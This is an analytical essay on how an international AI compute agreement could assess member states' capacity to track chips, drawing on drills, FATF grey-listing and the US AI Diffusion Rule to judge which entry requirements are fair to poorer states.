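The weakest ability is the better guide when the work forms a chain. To stop a secret training run, for instance, officials have to find the cluster, get into the building and recognise what they see. If they would manage these with probabilities of 90, 90 and 20 per cent, the chance that they manage all three is

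0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 16 per cent.

The average of the three is 67 per cent, which is far too optimistic. The weakest, at 20 per cent, is close to the true figure. The port state has the same problem, because chips that leave unnoticed soon make its excellent register wrong. Albright and colleagues describe smugglers who look for the "weak links" among countries, and smugglers would presumably look for weak links within a country too.

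The weakest ability misleads when there are several ways to do the same job. Suppose that customs officers have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a hidden cluster, the electricity company 50 per cent and a whistleblower 30 per cent. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 72 per cent.

A state with poor customs controls but a very alert electricity company could be good at finding large computing clusters, so rejecting it for its customs score would be unreasonable.

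The average is the right measure when shortfalls add up. A donor estimating how much help a state needs might reasonably count the missing points, which come to 18 for the port state and 30 for the landlocked one. Even then, some points cost more to gain than others, and a year of customs training may do less than adding one clause to a licence.

Setting a minimum for every ability also makes scoring errors more serious. Suppose a state deserves exactly 4 for all six abilities, and assessors have an independent 10 per cent chance of marking each one too low. The chance that at least one mark falls below 4, and the state fails by mistake, is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47 per cent. A second team should therefore recheck any mark that would keep a state out.

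ICAO's combination seems a sensible model. An AI agreement could publish the full profile, use the average to direct aid, and set minimums only where one failure would undo the rest of the work. For the port state, that means accepting it as a member but holding back large shipments of chips until its export enforcement reaches 4.

### Fifty chips in a week

All these scores still depend on someone's opinion of an office. A drill would test what the office can do. The international body could send a national authority the serial numbers of 50 chips that sellers shipped to the country and give it seven days to report where each one is. Inspectors would then visit some of the addresses.

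The serial numbers should come from chip makers' sales records and other members' export records. If they came from the state's own register, the drill would test only chips the state already knew about. In the example of the leased building, the country had 2,000 chips on its register and 10,000 it did not know about. If the sellers' records gave the right country, about 42 of the 50 chips would be in the leased building. If smugglers had bought the 10,000 chips through a company in another country, none of them would be on the list, and the office would pass.

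Requiring the office to trace all 50 chips would be too strict. Even an office that can trace 95 per cent of the country's chips has only an 8 per cent chance of tracing all 50. With a pass mark of 45, that office would pass about 96 per cent of the time, while one that can trace only 80 per cent would pass about 5 per cent of the time. The drill therefore separates good offices from poor ones fairly well, and it takes two or three officials a busy week.

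Picking chips purely at random could miss the small sites. Suppose a country has 10,000 chips in one data centre and 120 spread over universities and banks. If the body picked 50 at random, there would be a better than even chance that all of them came from the data centre, in which case the office could pass by calling that one site. It would be better to take 25 from the data centre and 25 from everywhere else, and to score the two groups separately.

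Customs officers could be tested with a drill too. American investigators have tested airport screeners by sending colleagues through with fake bombs and weapons, and ABC News reported in 2015 that the screeners had missed 67 of 70. A survey of the screeners' training courses would not have revealed that failure rate. A drill for chips could present officers with 20 opened crates, four of them containing AI servers, which would at least show whether they can recognise the servers. Hiding one mislabelled crate in ordinary freight would prove little, because officers who open 5 per cent of shipments would probably never open it.

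A state's response to real events can also show how ready it is, at no extra cost. Health officials have adopted a target called 7-1-7: detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one and complete the first response within another seven. Bochner and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Global Health*, applied it to 41 outbreaks in five countries and found that officials had met all three deadlines in 11 of them. Timing each step separately also showed where delays arose. Members of an AI agreement could time how long a state takes to notice that a chip has stopped reporting, tell the other members and find out why it stopped.

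A drill measures only a state's ability to do the tasks it covers. An office could become very good at tracing 50 chips and still be unable to spot a false customs form. A government that wanted to cheat could carry out every drill honestly and pass while hiding a building, so members would still need inspections and intelligence to judge intent.

### Gaming, old scores and the choice of assessors

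Governments try to raise their scores, and the easiest way to raise a score based on documents is to publish a strategy or pass a law without hiring anyone to enforce it. Oxford Insights invites governments to submit evidence of their work, which is a fair way to correct omissions but favours ministries with staff to spare. The average Peddling Peril score rose from 546 to 579 between the 2021 and 2023 editions. Albright and colleagues take this as a sign of better controls, though some of the rise may also come from governments learning what earns points.

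The assessor can also come under pressure. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them, and governments advertised their ranks to investors. It ended the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data. Investigators from an outside law firm reported that the bank's staff had changed figures under pressure from its leaders, which raised China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. An AI agreement that rationed chips by readiness score would give governments a much stronger motive to pressure the assessor.

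Drills are harder to game if the date is a surprise. The body could announce a three-month period and choose a day within it at random. It should also change the tasks from year to year, or offices will prepare for the fifty serial numbers and neglect everything else.

Scores also go out of date quickly, and a high score does not guarantee that a state will stay ready. NTI found in 2026 that the countries most responsible for advancing nuclear security were retreating just as the risks were growing. The IMF's figures are for 2023, and most of the world's AI chips have come into use since then. If only one person in an office understands the registry, a score can become useless when that person resigns. An AI agreement should require a new assessment whenever something important changes, such as the approval of a large data centre or the loss of half the registry's staff, and at least every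 two years even if nothing does.

It is also hard to decide who should assess a state's readiness. A government assessing itself has a reason to be generous, although its officials know things that an outsider would need months to discover. Private institutes can be blunter, but they work mostly from public information, and the condition of a chip register is rarely public. Foreign governments have the staff and access, but they also have their own interests. Malaysia would have good reason to object if American officials alone decided whether it was fit to receive American chips, and the United States would probably not accept a Chinese assessment of American readiness.

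The international body should therefore run the drills, with assessors from at least two regions and none from the state's main chip supplier or a close rival. The government could score itself first, as in the health evaluations, and explain any large difference from the assessors' marks. The government should also see the draft profile and be able to demand a second drill. The body could then publish the profile but withhold addresses and any weakness that a smuggler could exploit immediately. Publishing a failure before the government has had time to fix it could frighten off lenders, as financial blacklists do, so after a first failure the body should normally visit, offer help and set a date for the next attempt.

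## When does a technical requirement shut out poorer states without good reason?

Even an honest assessor can treat a state unfairly by applying the wrong standard. Suppose an agreement admits only states with their own laboratory for testing frontier models. The rule would apply equally to every state, but it would exclude most of them, including some with no models to test and only a few dozen chips to count. Governments and researchers already disagree about whether rules like this are sensible precautions or disguised barriers.

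### The case for demanding capacity

The argument for strict requirements is that a cheat would go wherever detection is least likely. Suppose 49 members each have a 90 per cent chance of noticing a hidden data centre, and a fiftieth has a 20 per cent chance. A developer planning a secret training run would choose the fiftieth country, so all fifty members would be relying on about a 20 per cent chance of detection.

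Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would stop profitable work in return for confidence that nobody else was continuing it. If they lost that confidence, they would have a reason to leave, and the agreement would probably collapse. Members would also find it easier to buy AI chips, so admitting a state that can't track its chips could put more of them where they are hardest to monitor.

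A technical requirement can shut out poor countries without any prejudice against them, because a state with no inspectors is a risk to the others even if it has a good reason for lacking them.

### The case that the standards only look neutral

The opposing argument is that rich states design requirements around offices they already have, then treat a country without such an office as unable to do the work. The price is also the same for every country. A team that reproduces test results costs about $5 million a year by the earlier estimate. For a country that produces $20 billion a year, that is about 1,500 times as large a share of the economy as it is for the United States.

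Writers outside the rich countries have made parts of this case. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, quotes a forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Only $1.7 trillion of that, or 11 per cent, would reach the Global South, where more than four-fifths of the world's people live. If the forecast is roughly right, an entry rule that slows the supply of chips to these countries would worsen that inequality.

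Fudan University, in Shanghai, published an analysis that objects more directly to a planned American review of large chip purchases. A buyer of more than 1,000 chips would probably need American government approval, and would have to reveal the purpose of its data centre and other commercial secrets. The analysis calls this "a largely one-way transparency requirement". China has an obvious interest in this criticism, but anyone can check whether the states that write a requirement also accept it.

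The best-known evidence of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. Of 193 UN members, seven belonged to all seven of the prominent AI governance initiatives it examined, and 118 belonged to none. Most of the 118 are in the Global South, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. The UN was still citing the figure a year later (UN Geneva, 2025).

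The count does not show why states were absent. None of the seven initiatives required a chip register or a testing laboratory, and one was a statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies, so no outsider could have belonged to all of them. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* argues that it makes sense for the G7 countries to have taken the lead, since AI has advanced most there. Missing these initiatives has probably done the 118 little harm so far, since AI governance is still largely voluntary, according to a UN scientific panel cited in Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

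The count is therefore weak evidence that technical requirements have kept any state out, but it is better evidence about who would write a binding agreement's requirements. Two existing systems for sorting countries show why it matters who writes them.

### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and it publicly lists countries that fall short. The G7 countries and the European Commission created it along with Australia and seven smaller European states. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe how it evaluates a country:

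1. At least six months before a visit, FATF staff agree a timetable with the government, which then sends its laws and data.
2. About five experts in law, finance and policing visit for around ten working days.
3. Over at least 27 weeks, the experts draft a report, and the government comments on it and can dispute its marks.
4. The plenary, a meeting of the members, decides the final text and whether to list the country.

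Three times a year, the FATF updates its "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and its "black list" of countries that have not cooperated or have made too little progress.

Many banks build the grey list into their compliance software, so payments to a listed country get extra checks and some banks cut ties with banks there, even though grey-listing does not ban any transaction. Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. The damage was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and leaving the list reversed only 40 to 70 per cent of it.

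Kida and Paetzold's IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) found a much larger fall, of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. The Shift News' *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted* applied that figure to Malta and estimated a loss of about €247 million. The newer estimates would give €42 million to €85 million. Some older studies, mostly using yearly data, found little effect, so the size of the damage is uncertain. But the newer, more detailed data show that money coming in falls more than money going out.

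Critics who suspect political bias often point to Pakistan. The FATF decided to grey-list it in 2018 after the United States proposed doing so, with support from Britain, France and Germany, according to the news site ProPakistani. The site also reports an estimate that grey-listings between 2008 and 2019 may have cost Pakistan $38 billion in output, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the country's other economic troubles. But the FATF also grey-listed Malta, an EU member, in 2021, according to BusinessNow.mt.

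The lists also have a subtler bias in what they leave out. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for knowing who really owns companies, a serious weakness in a country where so many companies are registered. The United States was not grey-listed, because listing requires many failings and most of its other marks were better. Such a threshold is defensible, but a single failing in a very large country can do more harm than many failings in a small one.

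The pressure has produced some real changes. In February 2020, while Pakistan was trying to stay off the black list, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of a militant group, of financing terrorism. Pakistan left the grey list in 2022 after completing a long reform plan. But Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Lagarda and Verastegui also stress that their results measure financial pressure and cannot show whether money laundering fell.

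De Koker and colleagues (2023) also associate grey-listing with less development aid and less lending by international banks. A country that fails because it has too few trained officials may then have more trouble paying for them, which should concern anyone planning a similar system for AI. The FATF seems to have accepted part of the criticism. Since October 2024 it has concentrated on reviewing its own members, high-income countries, and countries with large financial sectors, and it gives priority to the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk.

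### What the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers rested on

The FATF at least examines a country before it lists it. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted the whole world for access to AI chips in one document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created three tiers:

- **Top:** the United States and 18 partners, whose companies could get advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
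- **Middle:** most other countries, each with a cap on chips bought under ordinary licences.
- **Bottom:** Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, for which the bureau would normally refuse licences.

To qualify for the rule's top tier, a country needed government measures against the diversion of advanced technology and an "ecosystem" in which firms would use AI to advance the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The second criterion concerns a country's usefulness as an ally rather than its ability to prevent chip smuggling.

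Capacity alone doesn't easily explain the resulting list. It included ten EU members but left out 17 others, including Poland, Portugal and Estonia, although all 27 apply the same EU regulation on exports of sensitive goods. Differences in enforcement may have justified some of the unequal treatment, but the published rule contained no assessment of each country. Singapore, which is richer than most top-tier countries, was in the middle tier.

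Every middle-tier country had the same cap for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. That would have been one chip for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India. A country could up to double its cap by giving the US government security assurances. Small orders didn't need a licence, and approved data centre companies had separate, larger allowances. The cap would have limited countries with enough money to build an AI industry but would hardly have affected the poorest ones.

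The bureau also openly intended the allowances for approved companies from middle-tier countries to lag about 12 months behind the size of cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. A middle-tier country could not have removed that gap, however good its customs service was. The rule also let approved companies from the top tier build in many countries under one authorisation, while a local competitor needed approval for each country.

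On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau formally removed most of its text only on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced new licences after the Megaspeed affair.

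That rule labels Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Singapore's government replied that the country is a trusted business hub "underpinned by a strong rule of law" (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). The exemption for American-owned buyers makes the label harder to defend. Servers shipped out of Johor go through the same ports and the same customs officers whether their owner is American or Malaysian. Washington can punish an American owner more easily, which is a real difference, but that has nothing to do with Malaysia's ability to control its border.

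### Five questions for any requirement

The two cases suggest a test that a government could apply to any proposed condition of membership:

1. Does the requirement follow from a duty that this particular state will have?
2. Could somebody else do the work?
3. Can the state get help in time?
4. Do the founding members meet the requirement themselves?
5. Who decides whether a state has met it, and can the state appeal?

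If the answer to the first question is no, the agreement should drop the requirement for that state. For example, American licences to sell AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly obliged the buyers to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home (3DTested, *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). That investment does not help officials in either country find a missing server.

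The other answers usually call for changing a requirement. If someone else can do the work, the state should be allowed to rely on them. If help exists but will take a year, the state should get a year to comply, with a limit on its chip imports until then. If the founders do not meet the standard, they should have to meet it by the same date as everyone else. Their failure does not justify exempting a country with 10,000 chips, because somebody still needs to know where those chips are.

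A founder could evade the first question by inventing a duty to match the requirement it wants, so the duty must be tied to something that could go wrong in the country that takes it on. "Every member shall advance AI safety" is too vague, because it could justify demanding almost any institution, while "A member shall know where its AI chips are" can justify little more than a register of chips.

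Both cases do worst on the fifth question. The FATF lets a government argue its side before the plenary, but the plenary makes the final decision. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day the Bureau of Industry and Security published it, and the bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Malaysia can write to the bureau, but it cannot appeal the label to anyone independent of the US government.

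An AI agreement could do better at fairly low cost. A panel of three people, chosen by the same rules as the assessors, could hear an appeal within 60 days. The panel would see the evidence behind the decision, with secret sources removed. Large shipments would stay on hold during the appeal so that a state could not use the process to import chips, but existing data centres would keep running unless there was evidence of a violation.

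### Applying the test to three requirements

The table applies the test to three requirements that an AI agreement might include. The answers assume an agreement led by the United States and China, as in MIRI's draft.

| Question | National evaluation institute | Compute registry | Chips only from approved makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow from this state's duties? | Rarely, unless the state has a frontier developer | Yes, if the state has chips or may import them | Partly, because inspectors need chips they can check |
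| Could somebody else do it? | Yes, a regional or foreign team | Partly, but not the legal powers | Yes, inspectors can visit instead |
| Is help available? | Some, such as free software and joint tests | Little, though it would be cheap to provide | None for replacing older chips |
| Do the founders meet it? | The United States does | The United States does not | China would not, if Washington wrote the list |
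| Who should decide? | The international body | The international body, after a drill | Engineers from several countries |
| **Verdict** | **Unfair to most states** | **Fair, if it depends on the number of chips** | **Unfair as a list of companies** |

Requiring a national evaluation institute is the clearest case of turning a rich country's institution into a standard. A member with no frontier developer needs to be able to question other people's results, and a share in a regional office is enough for that. Building an institute would not solve the problem even for a state that has such a developer, because other members would have good reason to doubt its verdict on a national champion. Requiring a law that gives outside evaluators access to the model would be more useful.

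The registry requirement is justified, even though it might keep some states out for a time. Only the state itself can create the legal powers a registry needs, and lighter terms like those of the small-compute protocol would keep the burden modest for a state with a few servers. But Kenya could fairly ask why it should register 24 chips while the United States, a founder with most of the world's supply, has no national register. The American register should therefore be due first.

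The requirement to use chips from approved makers is the hardest of the three to judge. Inspectors who rely on chips that report on themselves have to trust whoever made them, so a short list of trusted companies would be a practical shortcut. The United States already keeps such a list for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* names approved chip designers, including AMD, Intel, Nokia and MediaTek. If a designer is not approved, the factory making its chips has to presume that certain advanced ones are restricted AI chips until it can show otherwise.

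In an AI agreement, a list like that would protect the listed companies' sales as well as everyone's security. When the bureau announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it also warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. A trade dispute could disqualify a poor country that had bought those chips because they were cheaper or easier to get. A list that covered only chips with the newest reporting functions could also disqualify a university with second-hand H100s.

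A fairer agreement would publish what a chip must be able to do and let any maker submit one for testing. Owners could keep chips that fail if they accept more inspection visits. Replacing three servers at a university would cost about $750,000, while one extra visit a year would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

### Does leniency create havens?

The strongest objection to giving poor states easier terms is that developers with something to hide will rent facilities there.

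There is some evidence for the worry. After Washington said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies may have bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a person in the supply chain put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. The bureau says it only clarified a licence requirement that had existed since 2023. If the chips did move, an unclear American rule was at least as much to blame as any weakness in Malaysia.

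Whether it is safer to keep a weak state out depends mainly on how many chips it could get anyway. Let p be the chance of catching a violation there if the state is a member, and q the chance if it is not. Let s be the share of its planned chips that it would still obtain as an outsider. If owners inside and outside the agreement are equally likely to cheat, exclusion leaves less unwatched computing power only when

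s × (1 − q) < 1 − p.

Suppose foreign intelligence alone would catch 10 per cent of a country's violations, and admitting the country as a very weak member would raise that to 40 per cent. Exclusion is then safer if the country gets less than 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two-thirds, of the chips it wanted. If aid and inspectors raise the detection rate for members to 80 per cent, exclusion is safer only if the country gets less than 22 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that strict entry rules make most sense when suppliers are united in withholding chips and no aid or inspectors are available.

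Exclusion creates a haven of its own when these conditions fail. A country with 10,000 chips keeps them if it is refused entry, but inspectors lose the right to visit. A country that can buy from a supplier outside the agreement may acquire chips that nobody has recorded. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports that critics of the Diffusion Rule feared this kind of outcome, predicting that rival chip makers would fill the gap left by the restrictions. Grey-listing may have a similar effect on money, since Lagarda and Verastegui warn that people in a listed country may switch to informal transfers and cryptocurrencies, which their own data do not cover.

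The calculation also leaves out the option of admitting a weak state while exporters hold back large chip shipments. Inspectors would keep their access, and a cheat would find few chips there to rent. Weak states should get leniency on the kind of office they run and how long they have to build it, but not on how many chips can arrive before anyone can count them.

The agreement should still exclude a government that has the capacity to comply but chooses not to, such as one that refuses to admit inspectors or keeps helping smugglers after other members have shown it the evidence. Exporters should refuse it chips even if it has an excellent testing laboratory, and the agreement should state what it must do to be admitted.
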